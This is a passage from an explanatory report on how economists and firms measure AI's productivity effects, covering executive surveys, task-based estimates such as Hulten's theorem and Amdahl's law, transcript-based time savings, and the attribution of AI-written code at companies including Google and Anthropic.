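A simpler approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, but better firms tend to adopt it first. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that UK firms with higher labour productivity, more employees and higher wages were more likely to use AI, even after controlling for industry and other characteristics.

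If stronger firms are more likely to adopt AI, a large gap can appear between adopters and non-adopters even when AI has no effect. In a hypothetical industry, half the firms are strong, with sales of $200,000 per employee, and half are weaker, with $150,000. If 80 percent of the strong firms and 40 percent of the weaker ones adopt a useless AI system, the adopters average about $183,000 and the non-adopters $162,500. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that AI raises sales per employee by 13 percent.

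Comparing growth instead of levels helps only partly. Yotzov and colleagues also found that firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to be using AI. AI may have caused the growth, or growing firms may have had more money and attention for new technology. Studies that follow the same firms before and after adoption can account for some of these differences.

### What executives report

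Another option is to ask executives directly. Two large surveys did so between November 2025 and January 2026, with quite different results.

| | Four-country survey | CFO survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers |
| Outcome | Volume of sales per employee | Output per worker |
| Period | Past three and next three years | Past and next 12 months |
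| Average reported gain | 0.29% | 1.8% |
| Average expected gain | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The four-country figures come from the March 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI*. Yotzov and colleagues asked firms how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect. In the abstract of the first version, they wrote that "over 80%" reported no effect on employment or productivity. The average expected gain was the same in both versions. US executives expected the largest gain, 2.3 percent over the next three years, compared with 1.9 percent in the UK and 0.9 percent in Germany and Australia.

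Executives chose from five answers, and the averages depend on how the researchers turned these into numbers. They counted any increase of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent and any smaller increase as 2.5 percent. An executive who believed that AI had doubled sales per employee would count the same in the average as one who believed it had raised them by 6 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on the CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The survey asked executives how their firm's use of AI had affected outcomes including output per worker, revenue and total employment. They chose from seven answers, ranging from an increase of more than 10 percent to a decrease of more than 10 percent. Of roughly 2,500 executives on the main panel, 602 responded, and the researchers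 recruited another 132 through other groups.

Because the list included revenue and employment, the researchers could check the answers against each other. Subtracting AI's reported effect on employment from its reported effect on revenue gives an implied change in revenue per worker. On average, this was only 0.6 percent in 2025, a third of the 1.8 percent that the same executives reported for output per worker. For 2026, the implied gain was 1.8 percent and the directly reported gain was 3.0 percent. In both years, at least half of the firms had an implied gain of zero or less, according to the summary statistics in Baslandze and colleagues' appendix.

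Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay, as in the J-curve, with work getting faster before revenue rises. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match shows only that executives expect the revenue to arrive. Lower prices could also explain the difference, since a firm that passes its savings on to customers can produce more per worker without earning more. The executives may also be too optimistic, which Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of survey data.

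The researchers then applied growth accounting to the implied gains, which executives had attributed entirely to AI. Extra capital per worker explained only about 15 percent of the gains, and the rest went into the residual, the part the method leaves unexplained. Most firms rent AI through subscriptions, which do not count as capital.

### What executives tell investors

Executives also discuss AI on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (July 2026) examined about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 listed US firms between 2000 and 2025. It searched for sentences with words related to productivity and used a language model to identify which of them concerned AI. The share of productivity sentences that concerned AI rose from 1.5 percent in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to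 IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

About 95 percent of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with 74 percent of the other productivity sentences. Lichtenberg reports that the forward-looking share has been steady since 2023. If large gains had already arrived, executives would probably be talking more about results by now, since they have good reason to tell investors about them.

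Few companies quantify AI's effects. In a Goldman Sachs analysis of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, management teams at 70 percent of the companies discussed AI on their calls, but only 10 percent quantified its effect on a specific use and 1 percent its effect on earnings (Fortune, March 2026).

The St. Louis researchers put more weight on what firms do, and found that firms whose executives spoke positively about AI had also increased their research spending and investment. This is good evidence that the executives believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right.

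### Can an executive know the answer?

Managers can often judge the effect of a particular use of AI. For example, they can see whether each employee handles more customer enquiries after the firm introduces an AI system, although other changes may have contributed. The effect on the whole firm is much harder to judge, because that requires estimating what the firm would have sold without AI.

The effects in these surveys are also small compared with ordinary changes in business. The median firm in the CFO survey had 118 employees. For a firm of that size, a gain of 0.29 percent equals the output of about a third of one employee, and a gain of 1.8 percent equals the output of about two. Winning or losing one large customer could easily hide either gain, so respondents who reported no effect may often have meant only that they couldn't see one.

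Yotzov and colleagues defend the survey method by citing their respondents' forecasting record. Firms that predicted one percentage point more growth in sales or employment later grew by about half a point more. This shows that executives know something about their firms' future, but not that they can estimate AI's contribution. A firm can improve its sales forecasts by comparing them with actual sales, but it never learns what its sales would have been without AI.

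Executives' own experience of AI may not help much either. In the four-country survey, they used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all.

When thousands of executives are surveyed, their independent errors tend to cancel out, because some will overestimate AI's effect and others will underestimate it. But if most have read the same optimistic forecasts, or all overlook the hours their staff spend correcting AI's mistakes, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without reducing the bias.

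## Can AI's contribution be added up task by task?

Growth accounting values AI at roughly what a firm pays for it. In the task-based method, the firm instead lists the tasks behind a product, assigns each its share of the cost, estimates what fraction of that cost AI saves, and adds up the savings.

The report firm could do this by timing its analyst. The minutes the analyst spends instructing the AI and correcting its work count against the step they belong to.

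| Step | Minutes before AI | Share of time | Saving with AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 16 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gathering figures | 40 | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Drafting | 80 | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Checking | 24 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 160 | 100% | | 40% |

The sum matches the fall in the analyst's average time from 160 minutes to 96. Labour made up about 84 percent of the firm's costs before it bought AI, so the firm saves about 34 percent of its total costs, minus the AI fee.

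The firm gets the right answer because it timed both ways of working. Researchers who study thousands of firms cannot do that, so they take task lists from databases, and estimates of the savings from experiments, expert ratings or AI models. Any errors in those estimates carry over into the total.

### Hulten's theorem

The usual justification for the sum is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy without distortions, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total factor productivity by the gain times the activity's weight, which is its sales divided by GDP:

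growth in total factor productivity ≈ sum over activities of (weight × productivity growth in that activity).

For a task that people do, the weight is roughly the task's share of all wages multiplied by labour's share of income. The theorem holds for small changes because firms that minimise costs have already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks. Adjusting that mix slightly barely changes costs, so only the direct saving counts.

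The best-known calculation for AI is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied four numbers:

- About 20 percent of US work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks on which AI could help.
- Firms could profitably automate about 23 percent of that work within ten years.
- AI would save about 27 percent of the labour cost of those tasks, the average result of two experiments.
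- Labour accounts for about 57 percent of costs in the industries concerned.

The result is a gain of about 0.7 percent in total factor productivity over the whole ten years. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones. On the other hand, the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used language models from early 2023 or earlier. Later calculations have mostly kept the formula and changed the inputs.

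### Large savings and Amdahl's law

When AI saves most of the time on a task, the change is no longer small, and a formula from computing is a safer starting point. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share. If a share *p* of the original time goes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

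If AI makes the tasks that take up 40 percent of the work time go five times as fast, all the work together takes 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the original time, so it goes about 1.47 times as fast. Even if those tasks took no time, the work would go only 1.67 times as fast.

Hulten's formula, applied in logarithms, gives 0.4 × ln 5 = 0.64 for the same case, which is a speed-up of 1.90. This differs from the Amdahl's law result because the two formulas make different assumptions about substitution between tasks. Amdahl's law assumes an elasticity of zero, meaning that the product needs the same amount of every task as before. The logarithmic sum is exact for large changes only if the elasticity is one, in which case the firm does more of the cheaper task and each task's share of cost stays the same. For a speed-up of 5 percent instead of fivefold, both formulas give a gain of about 2 percent.

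If tasks are complements, each improvement also reduces the value of the next. After the first fivefold speed-up, the sped-up work takes up only 12 percent of the remaining time. A second fivefold speed-up of that work would make the whole job just 10 percent faster.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) measured what Hulten's approximation leaves out for whole economies. Allowing for large changes almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. In the United States, slow-growing bottleneck industries accounted for a rising share of sales between 1948 and 2014, which reduced cumulative growth in total factor productivity by 20 percentage points.

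### What AI could do and what people use it for

Many published figures about AI and jobs concern exposure, the share of tasks on which AI could save substantial time. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) created a widely used measure by having people and the language model GPT-4 rate tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software built around it, could at least halve the time the task takes. The researchers estimated that around 80 percent of US workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected.

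*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applied these ratings to 7,894 listed US firms, using data on how many people each firm employs in each occupation. In the average firm, 17 percent of tasks were exposed to language models alone. The figure rises to 77 percent if firms build the models fully into their software, and to 47 percent if the tasks that need extra software count for half.

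Suppose all of a firm's tasks took equally long before it used AI, and AI then halved the time for every exposed task. By Amdahl's law, the firm would work 1.09 times as fast if 17 percent of its tasks were exposed and 1.63 times as fast if 77 percent were. The difference comes only from an assumption about software. The scores also don't measure what a firm does with AI, so two firms with the same mix of occupations get the same score even if one of them has banned it.

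*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates how many minutes AI could save on a task, rather than only whether it could halve the time. A language model plays a worker in a simulated interview with a labour economist, breaks a task into timed steps, and estimates how much time a chatbot would save on each. These estimates provide more detailed inputs for a task-by-task sum, but they are still predictions of what AI could save.

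Records of conversations with AI provide evidence of how people actually use it. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the tasks people bring to Claude to calculate the share of each occupation's working day that Claude could complete successfully. Data entry workers score highly although only two of their nine tasks appear in the records, because one of those two takes up most of their time. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but not the laboratory research that takes them the most time. Even a successful conversation may not replace any work, since a teacher can discuss a lecture with Claude and still spend just as long giving it.

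In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that asked how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the share of tasks that appear in Claude's usage records and lower than the theoretical exposure of their occupations. The survey over-represents heavy users, and the usage records cover only one company's products. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because users increasingly give long tasks to agents.

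### Time savings estimated from conversations

Adding up AI's contribution task by task also requires knowing how much time AI saves on each task. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) estimates these savings from 100,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI and how long the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI saved about 80 percent of that time. The estimated savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

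The researchers tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. Rewording the question made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between answers to different wordings across 1,800 conversations. They then compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. The developers' own estimates, made with full knowledge of the code, reached 0.50. Claude tended to overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones.

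These results are good enough for ranking tasks, but correlations don't show whether all the estimates are too high, because doubling every estimate would leave them unchanged. If a task takes 45 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, the saving is 60 percent, but if Claude estimates the time by hand at 90 minutes, the saving appears to be 80 percent.

The estimate of time spent with AI is probably the weaker one, because Claude has no record of what users do after the conversation ends. If someone spends 18 minutes with Claude on a 90-minute task and then another 20 minutes checking and revising the result, the saving is 58 percent instead of 80. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and that AI has even slowed people down.

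They then scaled the estimates up to the US economy. They weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, counted the saving on tasks missing from the sample as zero, and assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years while the models stayed the same. This gave an extra 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity and 1.1 percent a year in total factor productivity. Over ten years, the gain in total factor productivity is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the difference comes from the saving per task, since an 80 percent saving counts as 1.61 in the logarithmic formula, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. Claude also estimated how workers divide their time among tasks, so three of the main inputs came from the same model.

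In its January report, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million chat conversations and a million requests that customers' software sent directly to its models. The ranges below mostly reflect the difference between these two samples.

| Assumption | Extra US labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Savings multiplied by Claude's success rate | 1.0–1.2 |
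| Elasticity between tasks of 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both adjustments | 0.6–0.8 |
| Elasticity between tasks of 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method, including rare tasks | about 5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law within each occupation. This happens at 0.5 rather than zero because the formula keeps each worker's division of time fixed. Requiring people to keep doing the slow parts of their jobs therefore removes at least half of the estimated gain.

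The last row shows a more serious problem. The original method counts a task only if at least 200 of the million conversations are about it. Anthropic chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, so the second 1.8 does not independently confirm the first. Including tasks with as few as 15 conversations raises the estimate to about 5 points a year, because the method assumes that AI will save as much time on every instance of a task as it did in the conversations.

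Adding up AI's contribution by task assumes that AI would save the same share of time on every instance of a task. This is doubtful, because people choose the instances that suit AI. Suppose employees spend ten hours a week writing memos without AI, then start using it only for the routine ones, which had taken two of those hours, and save 80 percent of that time. They save 1.6 hours, but adding up by task gives eight. The success rates have the same bias, because people avoid asking for things they expect AI to get wrong.

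### Time savings estimated from coding transcripts

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applied a similar method to its own staff. It analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven technical employees had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

To estimate the time with AI, the author counted the ten-minute periods in which an employee typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if the employee was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, the author had another model, GPT-5, read condensed transcripts and estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output. The author instructed it to exclude failed attempts, abandoned work and agent setup. Dividing the second figure by the first gave time-saving factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the employee.

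Both figures are rough. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by people, and were usually higher. A single short message counts as ten minutes, and half an hour of reading code without typing counts as zero.

The author treats the factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the employees became. Employees specialise, so they would have done their usual work by hand faster than a typical experienced engineer. When several of them estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. The employees also used the agent only where they expected it to help, and they had other work to do.

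METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so the overall speed-up is 20/8, or 2.5. Amdahl's law gives the same result if *p* is coding's share of the time without AI, 80 percent, but only 1.6 if *p* is its share with AI, 50 percent.

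AI also leads people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One employee reviewed eight sets of code changes and judged that three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47 percent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Suppose someone with that proportion of extra work spends four hours producing what would have taken 16 hours by hand. The measured factor is 4, but if the extra work is worthless, AI has replaced only 8.5 hours of useful work and the factor falls to 2.1. The true value is probably in between, because people presumably think the extra tasks are worth the few minutes they take with AI, but not the hours they would take by hand.

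The upper bound is not strict, because some effects could push the true figure above it. An employee might gain more from AI on tasks outside Claude Code, although the author considers this unlikely for these seven. Running several agents at once may also bring gains. The employee with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at a time, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others, but the extra agents may have worked on less valuable tasks.

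### From saved time to output

A list of tasks can omit much of what takes time in a job. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that O*NET's descriptions often leave out relationships, judgement and unwritten knowledge. More specialised lists exist, such as Epoch AI's for AI research. But a list of what people did before AI will not include the work of instructing AI and checking its output.

This omission would cause a large error at the report firm. If the firm had applied the 80 percent saving from Claude conversations to gathering and drafting instead of timing its analyst, it would have predicted 64 minutes per report and 150 reports a month. The actual figures are 96 minutes and 100 reports. Saving time on one task can also add time to another. For example, an analyst who no longer gathers the figures may need longer to check them.

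Even a correct estimate of the time saved does not show how much output rose. With AI, the analyst can finish the original 60 reports in 96 hours instead of 160. If customers want only 60, output stays the same, and the firm gains only if it reduces the analyst's hours or finds a use for the 64 hours saved. If customers want more, the next step may limit output, as when software developers write code faster than their colleagues can review it.

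The sum can also miss gains, because it counts only the tasks the firm already does. The report firm might use the spare hours to sell clients a daily market update, which would have taken too long to write by hand. The revenue from that service would be partly due to AI, but the sum would leave it out because the update is not one of the original four steps.

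## What does the share of code written by AI measure?

A firm can calculate the authorship share by counting the items that AI generated, without estimating the time AI saves, as task-by-task sums require. Firms publish this share most often for software, where their tools already record every change to the code. The figures published in 2026 range from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent, but firms do not all count the same thing.

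### Google's figures

Google's series goes back to 2022, when Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* described a tool that completes lines as developers type. The tool generated 2.6 percent of new code.

The later figures come from executives. Pichai (2024), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave investors the first. Executives updated it while answering analysts' questions in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports the latest figure, which Pichai gave in a statement.

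| Date | AI's share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | New code "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| October 2025 | Nearly 50% | "all code generated by AI" |
| February 2026 | About 50% | Code "written by agents, coding agents" and then reviewed |
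| April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |

The wording changes almost every time. Checked-in code is code that developers have added to the company's shared codebase. If one accepted suggestion is enough for a change to "involve" AI, a 200-line change with a single AI-written line would count in full. The February 2026 wording is narrower because it refers to coding agents, which edit files and run code on their own. That figure should leave out suggestions that developers accepted one at a time. Taken literally, 50 percent in February 2026 represents more AI use than 50 percent in October 2025.

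The executives may have been speaking loosely. They gave a number and a phrase describing it, but no formula. In the trade press, CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) wrongly reported the 30 percent as a share of employees. The series is good evidence that AI's share of Google's code has grown a great deal, but it cannot support conclusions about differences of a few percentage points.

Other companies' figures are also hard to compare. Snap has reported that AI generates 65 percent of its new code. The figure for GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, is based on pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes. Agents started more than 40 percent of them in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request may contain one line or ten thousand, and the project's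 developers may reject it, so GitHub's figure is a share of proposals, not of finished code.

### How firms attribute code

For tools that complete code as a developer types, Google uses a formula that Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* sets out:

AI share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters).

The formula leaves out text that developers paste from elsewhere. Google used it to put AI's share of code at 50 percent in 2024, a few months before Pichai told investors that AI generated just over a quarter of new code. Pasted text could cause a gap of that size. If developers accept 400 characters from AI, type 400 and paste 800, AI's share is 50 percent by the formula but only 25 percent of everything that enters the files. It is unclear whether pasted text explains the difference between Google's two figures.

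The formula does not work for agents, because they write whole files without anyone accepting individual suggestions. A simple alternative is to tag each change, which many coding agents do by adding a note that names the agent as a co-author. The tag applies to the whole change, including any lines a person wrote, and it will be missing if a developer deletes it or copies the code from a chat window.

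Line-by-line records are more precise. With the open-source tool Git AI, agents report which lines they wrote, and the tool stores this alongside the code's history. Its developers reject detecting AI code from the text alone, which is sensible because a short, routine line looks the same whoever wrote it.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, would give such records a common format. Each record links a range of lines to the conversation and model that produced them, and labels the lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. If an agent writes a script that generates code, the standard attributes that code to the agent.

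To find the origin of a line, a developer looks up which saved revision last changed it and then finds the record for that revision. The developer needs the record because git blame, the usual command for the first step, cannot distinguish a human change from an AI one, according to *Agent Trace* (2026) by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. The second step can fail when developers combine revisions or rewrite their history, and Cursor's draft standard leaves that problem open. In April 2026, Thoughtworks saw only early interest in the standard.

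Even with perfect labels, a firm can calculate the AI share in several ways. Suppose 40 percent of its lines are labeled AI, 40 percent mixed, 15 percent human and 5 percent unknown. The firm could report 40 percent by counting only the AI lines, 60 percent by adding half of the mixed lines, or 80 percent by adding all of the mixed lines. If it also left the unknown lines out of the total, the 80 percent would become 84 percent.

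### One line of code under different rules

Suppose an AI system drafts a line that calculates a customer's bill:

`total=price*qty`

A developer notices that the AI has forgotten the customer's discount and adds it:

`total=price*qty*(1-discount)`

Finally a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, inserts spaces:

`total = price * qty * (1 - discount)`

| Rule | Who wrote the line? |
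|---|---|
| Accepted characters | 54% AI (15 characters accepted, 13 typed) |
| Author of the first draft | AI |
| Last person or AI system to edit | Human |
| Tag on the whole change | AI |
| Agent Trace label | Mixed |
| Last revision, if the formatter ran separately | Neither |

The case in the last row could cause trouble. If the formatter runs before the developer saves the change, an Agent Trace record can list the formatter as a tool that processed the code. If it runs later, the lookup leads to the formatter's revision, which may have no record of the AI or the developer. A team that reformats its whole codebase could lose the attribution of thousands of lines at once. The draft standard also allows tools to recognise a passage by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. This helps when lines move to another file, but an ordinary hash changes if the formatter adds even one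 space.

A firm could defend any of these rules and apply it consistently, but none of them reflects that the developer's 13 characters stopped the firm from overcharging its customers.

### Why Anthropic has two figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more. According to a footnote, the higher figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude.

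The lower figure is conservative in two other ways. Anthropic's attribution records omit some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude weren't written by a person either, such as code that conventional software generates.

A hypothetical example shows how much the share could depend on which lines are counted and how they are attributed. Engineers merge 1,000 lines of code, and the records attribute 820 of them to Claude, so the published share would be 82 percent. Of the other 180 lines, Claude wrote 30 that the records missed, conventional software generated 60, and people typed 90. Claude therefore wrote 850 of the 940 lines written by either Claude or a person, or 90 percent. If the engineers also produced 500 lines of scripts, 490 of them with Claude, including those lines would raise the share to 93 percent.

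Both of Anthropic's figures can therefore be true. The 80 percent figure is more useful to an outsider because it has a stated unit and comes from records that someone could check.

Some of the reported rise in Anthropic's share of AI-written code may come from better recording. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it launched Claude Code in February 2025, although Google was already reporting more than 25 percent. Before the launch, Anthropic's engineers copied Claude's suggestions out of a chat window, and attribution records can easily miss pasted code.

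### What developers estimate

Surveys of developers have produced lower figures. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked technology professionals what share of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted. EconoTimes reports that the average answer was 42 percent. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47 percent from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

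Sonar's question covers more than code written by AI, because "significantly assisted" could include code that a person typed on an AI system's advice. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, of whom 979 answered this question, and all of them had used AI at work in the past year. The broad wording and the lack of non-users should both push the average up, yet it is far below the figures from Google and Anthropic.

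Part of the difference is probably real, since AI companies are likely to use AI more than most firms do, and Sonar asked about 2025. Averaging developers' answers also matters. Suppose one developer produces 10,000 lines, 80 percent of them with AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10 percent with AI. Their answers average 45 percent, but AI wrote 74 percent of their combined code. If the heaviest users of AI also produce the most code, a survey that weights every developer equally will give a lower share than a count of lines.

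Managers gave higher estimates. In a survey for the software company New Relic, 67 percent of 200 US technology decision-makers said that AI generated or significantly refactored between 51 and 75 percent of their organisation's weekly code. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. The respondents worked at larger companies that already used AI for software. Few managers see enough of the code to judge such a share. EconoTimes points out that averaging these surveys with Google's figure would not give an industry-wide share, because the populations and definitions differ.

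### What the share can and cannot show

The share of code written by AI is good evidence that more engineers now direct AI systems and review what they write instead of typing code themselves. Google's rise from 2.6 to 75 percent is much too large to come from changes in wording alone, and engineers there have largely stopped typing code.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much effort AI saves. In 2022, when Google's completion tool added 2.6 percent of new code, it cut the time developers took for each coding iteration by 6 percent. In 2025, when AI's share was about 30 percent, Pichai estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity (the amount of software work completed in a given period) by 10 percent, according to 9to5Google. These are different measures of speed, and the second is only an executive's estimate, but the gain clearly did not grow in proportion to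 the share, which rose more than tenfold.

One reason is that typing is a small part of developing software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found across 718 firms that gains in coding do not fully pass through to software output, and that code review is the bottleneck for agents. Anthropic's engineers, who merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, have run into the same bottleneck.

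The share can also change because the mix of work changes. Suppose a firm writes 100,000 lines of code a month, half of them with AI. One month, it also has agents convert an old system to a new programming language, which adds another 100,000 lines. AI's share rises from 50 to 75 percent, although the engineers do the rest of their work as before. Google uses AI for such migrations, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes one that engineers and agents completed six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. The effect of these migrations on Google's overall share is unknown.

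A line count is also a bad measure of value. A firm may benefit more from ten lines that fix a security flaw than from a thousand lines of routine tests. Deleting code can also be valuable, but a count of existing lines leaves out deleted ones. And an AI system's share rises if it uses twice as many lines as a person would to write the same function.

The share also doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer who chooses the product, designs the system and rejects three bad drafts may be credited with no lines of code. Anthropic says people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

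The figure becomes less reliable when firms reward employees for raising it. Google has tied the use of AI to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta has set a 2026 target for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. An engineer short of such a target could ask an agent to make small edits that would be quicker to make by hand.

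Firms that want to know whether AI helps tend to look at other measures. *How 18 companies measure AI's impact in engineering*, by DX, which sells such measurements, found that almost all of the 18 track speed and quality together, for example by comparing the number of completed pull requests with the proportion of changes that cause failures. Some, including T-Mobile, still record how often developers accept AI suggestions, but they increasingly treat this as a sign of satisfaction with the tool.

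### Why the figure loses information near 100 percent

At 50 percent, AI writes one line for every line a person writes. At 90 percent it writes nine, and at 99 percent it writes ninety-nine. A move from 90 to 99 percent therefore multiplies the number of AI lines per human line by eleven, but it looks smaller than Google's move from 25 to 50 percent, which only tripled that number. Attribution errors also matter more when the AI share is this high. If the records mislabel 3 percent of lines, nobody can tell whether people wrote 1 percent of the code or 4 percent.

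The main problem, which better records would not solve, is that how the work is done can keep changing after people have stopped typing code. Two teams could both report that AI wrote 99 percent of their code. On one, engineers might specify every function and read every line the agent writes. On the other, a single engineer might give the agent a goal in the morning and look at the test results in the evening.

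Decades ago, compilers similarly took over the work of writing the instructions that processors run. They translate programmers' code into these instructions and now generate nearly all of them. No software company reports that share, because it is always close to 100 percent and doesn't show who designed the software.

Companies may already be moving to other measures. In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) gave no new figure for the share of code written by AI. He instead cited a Chrome browser team that expected to finish a two-year project in three months. Anthropic tracks how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task. That rate can keep falling long after Claude starts writing nearly all of the code.

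### Customer service and writing

In customer service, the nearest equivalent is the share of enquiries that AI closes without passing them to a person. Firms can count this from their logs, but they have to decide what "closed" means. If AI closes 700 of 1,000 enquiries and 100 of those customers later call back with the same problem, the share is 70 or 60 percent, depending on whether those 100 count as closed. The enquiries that AI closes are also likely to be the easier ones. In 2025, Pichai named customer service as a leading user of AI within Google, but he gave no share.

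There is no good equivalent of this measure for prose yet. People move text between chat windows, emails and documents, and most of these programs don't record where a sentence came from. Editors also rewrite prose more freely than developers rewrite working code, so much of the text would count as mixed. At most, a publisher could easily count AI drafts, as the report firm does.

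## Do firms that adopt AI produce more than they otherwise would?

The share of code written by AI describes how software teams work, but it does not measure how much less they would produce without AI. A firm cannot directly observe this difference, called the counterfactual contribution, because in any given month it either has the AI or does not. To estimate it, the firm needs a comparison group of similar people, teams or other firms without the AI.

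A firm's past output is a poor guide to what it would have produced without AI, because other things change at the same time. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among those that never bought it, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024. A firm that bought Copilot and saw the same one-third drop might easily have blamed AI. Firms that never bought Copilot are also a poor comparison, because the early buyers were larger and already hired more people each month before Copilot existed.

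### Random assignment and staggered adoption

The most reliable solution is to assign access to the AI at random. Access then doesn't depend on skill or ambition, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be the same on average. Some differences will remain by luck, but they shrink as the groups grow.

Firms rarely adopt software at random, so most studies of whole firms use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one software firm adopts AI and goes from 200 to 260 new features a year, while a similar firm without AI goes from 100 to 120. The second firm's output grew by 20 percent, so the adopter would presumably have reached 240 without AI. The estimated effect of AI is the 20 features above that, or about 8 percent.

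Comparing the growth of a firm that adopted AI with that of a firm that didn't shows AI's effect only if both would have grown at the same rate without it, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check that the firms grew at similar rates before the adoption, but not that they would have continued to. If the adopter bought AI because it had just won a large customer, the estimate of AI's effect will include that customer's orders.

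When firms adopt AI at different times, researchers can compare those that have adopted it with those that haven't yet. Because this staggered design covers many adoption dates, one unusual month affects the results less.

### Customer support

Customer support is a good place to start because companies already log how many problems each worker solves. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During customer chats, it suggested replies that workers could edit or ignore.

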